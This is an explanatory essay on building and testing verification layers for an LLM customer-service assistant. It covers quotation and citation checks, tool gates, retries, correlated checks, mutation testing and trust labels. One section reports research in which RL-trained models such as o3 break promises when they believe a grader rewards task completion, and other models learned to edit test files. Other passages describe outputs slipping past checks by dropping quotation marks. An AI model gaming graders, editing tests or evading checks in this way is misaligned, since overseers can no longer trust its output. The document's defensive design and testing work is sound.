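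For structured data, Anthropic suggests that developers ask for one line per field, such as "amount: 240.00", and parse the lines into a record. The code then has to confirm that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the service doesn't guarantee either. Anthropic also tells developers to skip any line that isn't one of the expected fields, such as a closing note. This is fine if the code discards the skipped lines, but if the application displays the full response, the customer reads unchecked text.

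The code can also withhold every sentence unless it has a citation or appears on a list of approved phrases, such as "Is there anything else I can help with?" Gaps in this list are easier to find than gaps in a list of things to catch, because somebody will soon notice that a harmless sentence was blocked, while a false sentence that gets through may go unnoticed for months. This makes the assistant stiffer, which is probably acceptable for refunds but not for a general chat product.

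### Paraphrases that avoid the quotation check

A quotation check only tests text that the model presents as a quotation. Removing the quotation marks from a failed quotation therefore removes the failure from the results, even if the false statement stays in the output.

In January 2026, the plaintiffs in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a brief that their side had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, the defendants pointed out invented citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law, and the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. The court found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) that the correction had removed quotation marks around the erroneous statements but kept the inaccurate descriptions. The new version still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for example, for the idea that fiduciaries almost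 always have a financial stake aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea.

The lawyer insisted that the cited authorities "are real" and supported his arguments. A lookup would have confirmed that *Perconti* exists, and that sentence contained no quotation to search for, so only someone who read the case could have found the error.

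A person made this correction at a firm that already had rules against such mistakes. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and that more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. The court ordered the lawyer at fault, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 and did not hold the firm jointly responsible.

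The same thing happened in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case about a family winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) counts 15 invented cases and eight fabricated quotations across three briefs. When the other side asked for sanctions, the plaintiffs filed a notice of corrections. According to *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties*, the notice removed some quotation marks but left the false statements of law in place.

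Code can catch a failed quotation that reappears without its quotation marks by storing every failed quotation and searching the next draft for the same words. A light rewording would escape this search, so the code should also send the revised version of the sentence that contained the quotation to a person or a model judge, however it is worded. A stricter design requires a quotation for every cited claim. A bare paraphrase then fails automatically, and the judge has a specific passage to compare with each claim.

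### Gaps in records and tool calls

**Free-text fields.** A text field can hold almost anything and still fit its schema, like the email of bare numerals in Chavan's test. If the airline adds a "note" field for staff to the refund record, the model could write that the customer is also owed a $50 voucher, and an employee might pay it. The airline could prevent this by replacing the free text with a list of reason codes, or by having code assemble the note from fields it has already checked. If staff need free text, the note should go through the same checks as the answer to the customer.

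Developers often add a fallback for output that the parser can't read, so that the customer doesn't see an error message. If it displays the raw text, the most irregular output gets the least checking. The evaluation code that recorded a rating of 3 whenever it couldn't parse an answer had a similar flaw. This is why complete mediation includes recovery from faults. A good remedy is to send all output through one final function that releases only output with a record of the checks it has passed.

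**A second tool with the same effect.** The cancellation gate only checks calls to `cancel_reservation`. If the airline later adds a tool for editing bookings that can also remove flights, the agent can cancel a booking unchecked by removing its last flight. The agent may do this without trying to get around the gate, simply because that tool's description best fits the request. The rule is safest in the database operation that releases a seat, because both tools have to use it. The layer can also reject calls to any tool that has neither a gate nor an explicit exemption, so that a tool the developers forgot to cover fails during testing.

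**Inputs that the model supplies.** The same gate can't determine why an insured customer wants to cancel. Adding a "reason" argument to the tool and accepting only "illness" would not solve this, because the model fills in that argument. The gate would be checking model output against a rule, with no evidence that the customer is ill. To find such gaps, the developer can list the inputs to every check and note who or what can write each one. The reason could instead come from a claim form that the customer submits. If no independent source exists, the gate should return "undecided" and pass the case to an employee.

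### Accident, selection and training

A model makes mistakes throughout its output, and some of them fall by accident where no check applies. Extending the checks to cover more of the output is enough to deal with these.

If software asks for a new answer whenever a check fails, it filters out the errors that the check can detect and keeps the others. Suppose that half of the wrong answers contain a false quotation, which the check detects, and the other half contain an uncited false claim, which it doesn't. With enough retries, nearly all the wrong answers that reach customers will contain uncited claims, although the model hasn't changed. Automatic prompt improvement can also favor errors that the check misses, which is how the placeholder instructions in Wahi's case came out best.

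In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's output, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader penalises false quotations but does not check unquoted claims, the model may learn to quote less instead of quoting accurately.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do what they believe a grader rewards. This is difficult to measure because the grader and the developers usually want the same thing. The researchers therefore created a conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that wants honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is:

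**gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards the opposite**

They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and can then finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

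| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grew on neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The gaps changed little over the same run when the conflict was between users, company leadership and a fictional law, so training seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular. The two models that had learned to edit test files showed the same pattern. On one style choice, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

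This is good evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes a grader rewards, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a citation check in a working product. Højmark and colleagues define "grader" broadly enough to include a monitor on a deployed model, but the invented documents described a grader used in training. The rising trend comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks, and versions with safety training might behave differently. The experiments also didn't measure whether models drop citations or quotations to pass a check. A check that runs only in the finished product doesn't train the model unless someone later uses its results for training.

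The late version was also more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A gap in the grader probably matters more with a model like this than with one that makes random mistakes. A developer who trains on a check's verdicts should therefore reserve at least one other check for measurement only.

The code can help to tell the causes apart by logging the share of uncited claims in the model's first attempts and in the answers that customers receive. If the share is higher in the delivered answers, selection is the likely cause. If it rises in the first attempts after a training run that used the check, training is a plausible cause, though a new model version can differ for many other reasons. If neither pattern appears, the uncovered errors are probably accidents.

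### A coverage audit of the airline answer

Baracaldo finds that enforcement tools usually handle one policy at a time, with no unified view of all the policies. An audit can provide that view if it starts from the output rather than from the list of checks, which covers only what somebody has already thought of.

Suppose that the assistant's answer has grown since the first example. It now has four sentences, a refund record with the new "note" field, and two tool calls. The layer consists of a citation lookup, a quotation search, a schema and the cancellation gate. For each item, the auditor writes down which check reads it and what plausible error that check would catch:

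| Item | Check that reads it | Plausible error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| "You are due a full refund." (cites P-14) | Citation lookup | None, since P-14 is on the list even if the claim is false |
| "Passengers who cancel within 24 hours of booking receive a full refund." | Quotation search | A changed word |
| "The money will reach your card within seven days." | None | None |
| "I have cancelled your booking." | None | None |
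| Booking code | Schema | None, since another customer's code also fits |
| Amount | Schema | None, since $420 also fits |
| Currency | Schema | None, since CAD also fits |
| Note | Schema | None, since any text fits |
| `cancel_reservation` call | Gate | A cancellation that the rules forbid |
| `send_email` call | None | None |

There are two ways to count. At least one check reads 7 of the 10 items, which gives a coverage of 70 percent. But the more useful figure is:

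**coverage = items with a check that would catch a plausible error ÷ all items**

By this count, coverage is 2 out of 10, or 20 percent. The large difference comes mainly from the schema, which reads four fields but covers none of them. An auditor who is unsure whether an item is covered can change it and run the checks again. If the checks still pass when $240 is changed to $420, they don't cover the amount.

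Most of the gaps in this answer are cheap to close. Code can compare the booking code, amount and currency with the airline's payment record, which covers three more items. It can also write the sentence about the cancellation itself, after the tool has reported success, and send a standard email instead of one that the model has written. If the airline drops the note as well, those three items are no longer model output. Seven items remain, and the checks cover five of them:

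**5 ÷ 7 ≈ 71 percent**

The other two are sentences. A judge can compare the claim that a refund is due with its source, P-14. The promise of payment within seven days has no source, so the model has to supply one or the code has to delete the sentence.

Adding ten trivial fields that code can verify would raise the percentage without making the answer any safer. The percentage also gives a wrong date in an email the same weight as a wrongful cancellation. The list of uncovered items is therefore more useful, and the airline should start with actions that are hard to undo. One answer is too small a sample, so the audit should include answers from every route, especially retries, fallbacks and saved notes, where developers are most likely to have forgotten a check.

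## Handling failed checks and testing the whole layer

When a check fails, the layer can respond in five main ways. The best one depends on how serious a wrong output would be and how long the reader can wait.

| Response | If a quotation from P-14 fails | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The customer gets a standard message and no answer | Errors that are costly or hard to undo |
| Remove the faulty part | Code deletes the quotation and the claim that rests on it | Lists and records whose items stand alone |
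| Show it as unverified | The customer sees the claim with a warning | Cheap errors, and readers who can check for themselves |
| Retry | The model writes a new answer | Slips the model can fix, if a few seconds' delay is acceptable |
| Pass to a person | An employee settles the case | Costly errors, if the customer can wait |

Blocking output that fails a check is easiest to accept when nobody is waiting for the output. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), software blocked publication until every quantitative claim in the paper's criteria matched a word-for-word quotation from a source. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed, although the author had read the sources and had no deadline. One contradicted its source and four were broader than the evidence. The final list had 26 claims, one of which was labeled as the author's own arithmetic. A strict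 block needs an exemption of this kind, or it will also stop sound statements that have no source.

*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) describes a project where removal is a suitable response to a failed check. A model extracted legal issues and references from about 330,000 Italian tax-court judgments, at roughly a third of a cent each. Code converts the references in each judgment and in the model's output to standard identifiers, then deletes any that appear only in the output. A list of references is still useful with one missing, but an answer to a customer may become wrong when a sentence is removed. Suppose the assistant writes, "You can get a refund until two hours before departure. On a promotional fare, this right ends 24 hours after booking." If the second sentence contains a misquotation and the code deletes it, the first is false for anyone on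 a promotional fare.

A warning keeps the sentence and adds no delay, but readers may take "unverified" to mean "false". In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a deterministic checker that traces the numbers in papers written by AI agents to the agents' own result files. Human annotators examined numbers the checker had not confirmed and found that most had a proper source (an estimated 57 percent in one sample and 72 percent in another). Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore send unconfirmed numbers to a person.

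Human review is expensive, and reviewers get tired. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed in September 2026 requiring a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. *GauntletScore* objects that a safeguard doesn't scale if it depends on a tired person remembering to check. An airline can at least have employees review only the cases that code has flagged, and show them the failed sentence beside the closest passage in P-14.

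### When the check itself breaks

A check can also crash, time out or return no verdict. A fail-open layer then lets the output through, while a fail-closed layer blocks it.

Reddy and colleagues' airline gates fail open, meaning that if a gate raises an exception, the software logs the error and the tool call goes ahead. They chose this so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate calls, which is reasonable on a benchmark, where a wrongful cancellation harms nobody.

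For a real airline, the choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a gate breaks on 1 percent of calls and 5 percent of calls are forbidden. Out of 10,000 calls, the gate breaks on 100. Failing open lets 5 forbidden calls through, and failing closed blocks 95 legitimate ones, so failing closed is better only if a wrongful cancellation does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. That may well be true if the airline resells the seat at once and an employee can clear a blocked call within minutes. It almost certainly isn't true for a tool that only looks up flight times.

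This sum assumes that gates break at random, but they often don't. The cancellation gate subtracts the booking time from the current time. If an old booking has no recorded booking time, the subtraction raises an exception on every attempt, so a fail-open layer would allow that booking's cancellation however late it was. A customer who found a request that crashes the gate could also exploit it. Failures are easier to notice in a fail-closed layer, because customers complain. In a fail-open layer, the only sign is a line in a log, so the airline needs an alarm that counts the exceptions.

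The system also needs a rule for whether to accept or reject cases that a check cannot decide. bibtex-updater, the reference checker that Kim and colleagues tested, caught 99.2 percent of the faulty references among those it could decide. When undecided references were counted as sound, it caught only 82.0 percent of all faulty references.

### What retrying does to the errors

Suppose that 80 percent of the assistant's answers are right, 15 percent are wrong and fail a check, and 5 percent are wrong but pass. If the software requests a new answer after every failure until one passes, the share of wrong answers that customers receive is:

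**5 ÷ (80 + 5) ≈ 5.9 percent**

Accuracy rises from 80 to 94.1 percent, and the model needs only about 1.2 attempts per answer. But every remaining error has passed the check, so nothing marks it as doubtful, and further attempts can't lower the 5.9 percent error rate. The error rate is slightly higher if the check also rejects right answers. If it rejects 8 of the 80 right answers, the rate is 5 ÷ 77, or 6.5 percent.

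The estimate assumes that attempts are independent and that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that the assistant always gets 75 questions out of 100 right. On each of the other 25, an attempt has a 20 percent chance of being right, a 60 percent chance of being wrong and failing the check, and a 20 percent chance of being wrong and passing. The first attempts still produce 80 right answers, 15 wrong answers that fail and 5 wrong answers that pass. But only the hard questions need retries, and an answer to a hard question that passes is as likely to be wrong as right. Half of the 25 hard questions therefore end with a wrong answer, so the error rate is 12.5 percent, about twice the original estimate.

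Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. Models wrote at least 200 solutions per task. The check was a benchmark's original tests, and a much larger set of tests exposed the wrong solutions that had passed it. The share of wrong solutions grew with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and slowly for others, because the easy tasks had already dropped out. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computation was free. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. Those models are now old, but the same problem arises with any check that misses some errors. On the airline's hard questions, a retry is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less harm than a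 right one does good, so the sensible limit for refunds is probably one retry before an employee takes over.

Error messages also make attempts dependent on each other. A good message helps, for example when the reason a gate gives leads the agent to an action that the policy allows. But the message also gives the model information about what passes. After "quotation not found", the model may copy the right sentence, or it may drop the quotation marks and keep the false claim. If it corrects 12 of the 15 caught errors and rewrites the other 3 so that they pass but are still wrong, 8 percent of the answers customers get are wrong. Feedback does worse than blind retrying once more than 5.9 percent of the caught errors get through this way. The message should therefore describe the missing evidence ("P-14 does not contain this sentence") and leave out the threshold ("similarity 0.79, minimum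 0.80").

The check also has to evaluate each new attempt from scratch. In the retail test by Reddy and colleagues, a faulty gate kept blocking corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

### Why stacked checks do not multiply

An obvious way to catch more errors is to add a second check. If two checks each miss 20 percent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing and the figure stays at 20 percent. Between these cases it depends on φ, the correlation between the misses, which is 0 for independent checks and 1 for identical misses:

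**share that both miss = 0.04 + 0.16 × φ**

Shared parts are a common cause of correlated failures between checks. The citation lookup and the quotation search may use the same parser, and if it misses a citation, neither check runs on that citation. If a quotation search and a model judge both use last year's version of P-14, they will both accept last year's rule.

Some errors are also hard for every check. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Failures were correlated in all 15 pairs of defences that the researchers could measure, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75, and more attacks got past the whole stack than they would have if the defences had failed independently. With those correlations, both checks in the example above would miss the same 8.8 to 16 percent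 of errors. Much of the correlation disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty, but the overall correlation is the relevant one for an airline because its real traffic mixes easy and hard cases.

Checks that work differently can make nearly independent errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared their code with a model verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, on 129 numbers. Of the 35 that lacked a proper source, the code wrongly accepted 6 and the model 11. If these errors were independent, both checks would be expected to wrongly accept about two of the same numbers, and they shared one. That is too few to measure the correlation well, particularly as the model saw only evidence that the code had retrieved for it. When both had to agree, they confirmed only 51 of the 94 properly sourced numbers.

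### Planting known faults

The only way to know how much a stack misses is to run it on errors whose location the tester already knows. For the airline, the procedure could be:

1. **Collect.** People confirm a few hundred real answers, records and tool calls as sound.
2. **Plant.** Code copies them and puts one fault in each copy, covering every type from the coverage audit. It changes P-14 to P-41, deletes a "not", turns $240 into $420, or substitutes another customer's booking code.
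3. **Run.** Every check tests every item, even if another check has already rejected it.
4. **Count.** For each check and fault type, the tester calculates the detection rate on the faulty copies and the false positive rate on the originals, then counts the faults that all the checks missed.
5. **Audit.** For each rule, a person reads a sample of what it rejected and records how many rejections were right. A single bad rule, like the baggage gate, can hide in a good average.

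Testing a check on only a few planted faults gives weak assurance. If the check catches all *n* planted faults of one type, its true miss rate for that type could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. That is 10 percent for 30 faults and 1 percent for 300.

The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested their checker with decoys, which are reported numbers changed slightly, such as 0.4590 for 0.4583. Searching the result files for the value accepted 87 percent of the decoys, because the files contain so many numbers. The full checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file, and requires the true value to score better than ten nearby values. It accepted 1.3 percent of the decoys.

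The checker did worse on real errors, accepting 7 out of 53, or 13 percent. In 47 of the 53 cases, the number appeared in the agent's files but was the wrong one, such as a result from a different experiment or a standard deviation that the paper presented as a mean. Testing with only planted decoys would have badly underestimated the miss rate. For an airline, the equivalent error is a real fee from the wrong row of the fare table.

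### Mutating the rules

Planted faults test the output checks, but someone also has to test whether the airline would notice a broken rule. Mutation testing does this by making small changes to the code, one per copy, and running the test suite on each copy. Engineers say that a test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the altered copy. These mutants of the cancellation gate each need a particular test:

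| Change to the gate | Booking that exposes it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The limit becomes 25 hours | Uninsured Basic fare, booked 24.5 hours ago | Reject |
| The departure rule disappears | Booked last night, first flight flown this morning | Reject |
| The Flex rule disappears | Uninsured Flex fare, booked three days ago | Allow |
| The "No such booking" rule disappears | A code that belongs to no booking | Reject |

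In the last case, the altered gate crashes when it tries to read the missing booking, and a fail-open layer then allows the call. Some mutants are harmless. For example, swapping the Flex and insurance rules never changes a verdict, so no test can detect it.

Missing restrictions are especially easy to overlook. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 mutants of ten multi-agent AI systems. The baseline test suites detected only 19 to 28 percent of the mutants that had lost a restriction, the lowest rate for any type of fault. This is probably because an agent can still finish its task without the restriction, so tests of task success still pass.

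Widely used Python libraries have similar gaps. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found that existing tests killed 58.6 percent of the mutants in recently changed code for SciPy, 54.0 percent for Qiskit and 16.0 percent for pandas. Asking a model to write the missing tests is also risky, because many of the model-written tests enforced an existing fault. Such a test passes while the bug is there and fails when somebody fixes it. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) requires each new test to pass twice on the unchanged code, which removes unreliable tests but not tests that enforce a bug. A person should therefore take the expected verdicts from the written policy, without looking at the gate.

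### Rerunning the tests and sampling what passed

The airline should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, a prompt, a schema, the parser or the format of its documents, and whenever an outside registry changes. Kim and colleagues found that just rewording the prompt moved a model judge's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Old gates can also make a new agent perform worse. With gpt-5.2, three of the airline tasks where gates rejected calls went worse than they had without gates.

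Some changes come without notice, such as the shift in Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate under the same model name. A short test run on a fixed schedule would reveal them.

Planted faults cover only errors that somebody thought of, so people also need to read a random sample of outputs that passed every check. If 5.9 percent of delivered answers are wrong, a sample of 100 should contain about six wrong answers. Answers that passed only after a retry should be sampled more heavily, since they come mostly from hard questions.

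The reviewers shouldn't see the checks' verdicts. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), an automatic checker gave the right verdict on only 12 of 29 misleading claims and marked most of the others as verified. The participants, who could use the checker, got 15 of the 29 right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' annotators never saw the code's verdict, and two of them agreed on 94 percent of the claims they both labelled. Planting a few faults in the sample shows how many errors the reviewers miss.

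### Citations, labels and trust

Readers rarely check sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that the rates at which people hovered over and clicked on references were both below 25 percent on every platform. Satisfaction was still mostly high, even for systems with less accurate references.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, and some participants got random links taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more, and five citations did no better than one. Participants hovered over a link in only 9.8 percent of the answers that had any. When they hovered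 over random links, their average rating was 7.55, statistically no different from the 7.73 for answers without citations, so the extra trust from random links seems to have depended on participants not checking them.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links raised trust and willingness to share as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect varied by topic and was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

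In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected users' preferences between AI search answers, people favoured answers with more citations, including irrelevant ones. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, were more careful and clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations.

The evidence on labels is thinner. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), a small study, found that adding verification features to an AI tool raised trust in its output. One participant said the comparison feature increased her trust even when the double-check had no result. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied a university course whose AI-written materials were labeled as verified by an expert. Students treated the label as a substitute for checking, and their trust depended on a tutor they knew. According to the study, such a label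 can keep reassuring people after the checking behind it has become cursory. Neither study tested a label from an automatic layer, but a bare "verified" on an airline's answer would probably also suggest more than a text search can establish.

The safest wording names the property that the code tested:

| What the layer did | Wording that claims too much | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Found P-14 on the list of supplied documents | "Verified source" | "The assistant received policy P-14 before answering." |
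| Found the quotation in P-14 | "Verified answer" | "These words appear in policy P-14, version of 3 March 2026." |
| Found a matching record in Crossref | "Citation verified" | "Crossref lists a work with this title and these authors. We have not checked what it says." |
| Found no matching record | "Fake reference" | "We found no record of this work in Crossref or OpenAlex. It may still exist." |
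| Asked a model to compare the claim with P-14 | "Fact-checked" | "An AI model judged that P-14 supports this answer. It can be wrong." |
| Could not run the quotation search | "Unverified" | "We could not check this quotation because our policy store was unavailable." |

Warnings have side effects too. Li and Aral coloured parts of the answers to show how confident the model was, which lowered trust even when the colours marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which an "unsure" verdict from a model also influenced readers. An airline that attaches a warning to every harmless sentence may therefore make customers doubt its correct answers.

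Many customers won't read even a precise label, so the passage itself should appear next to the claim. A model's explanation is a poor substitute for the passage. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged data that an AI had extracted from documents, and those who saw a model's explanations were less likely to notice errors.

The airline should keep a record for each label of which check ran, when it ran, and which version of the document it used. When P-14 changes, code can then find the saved answers that need a new check and remove their labels until the new check has run.
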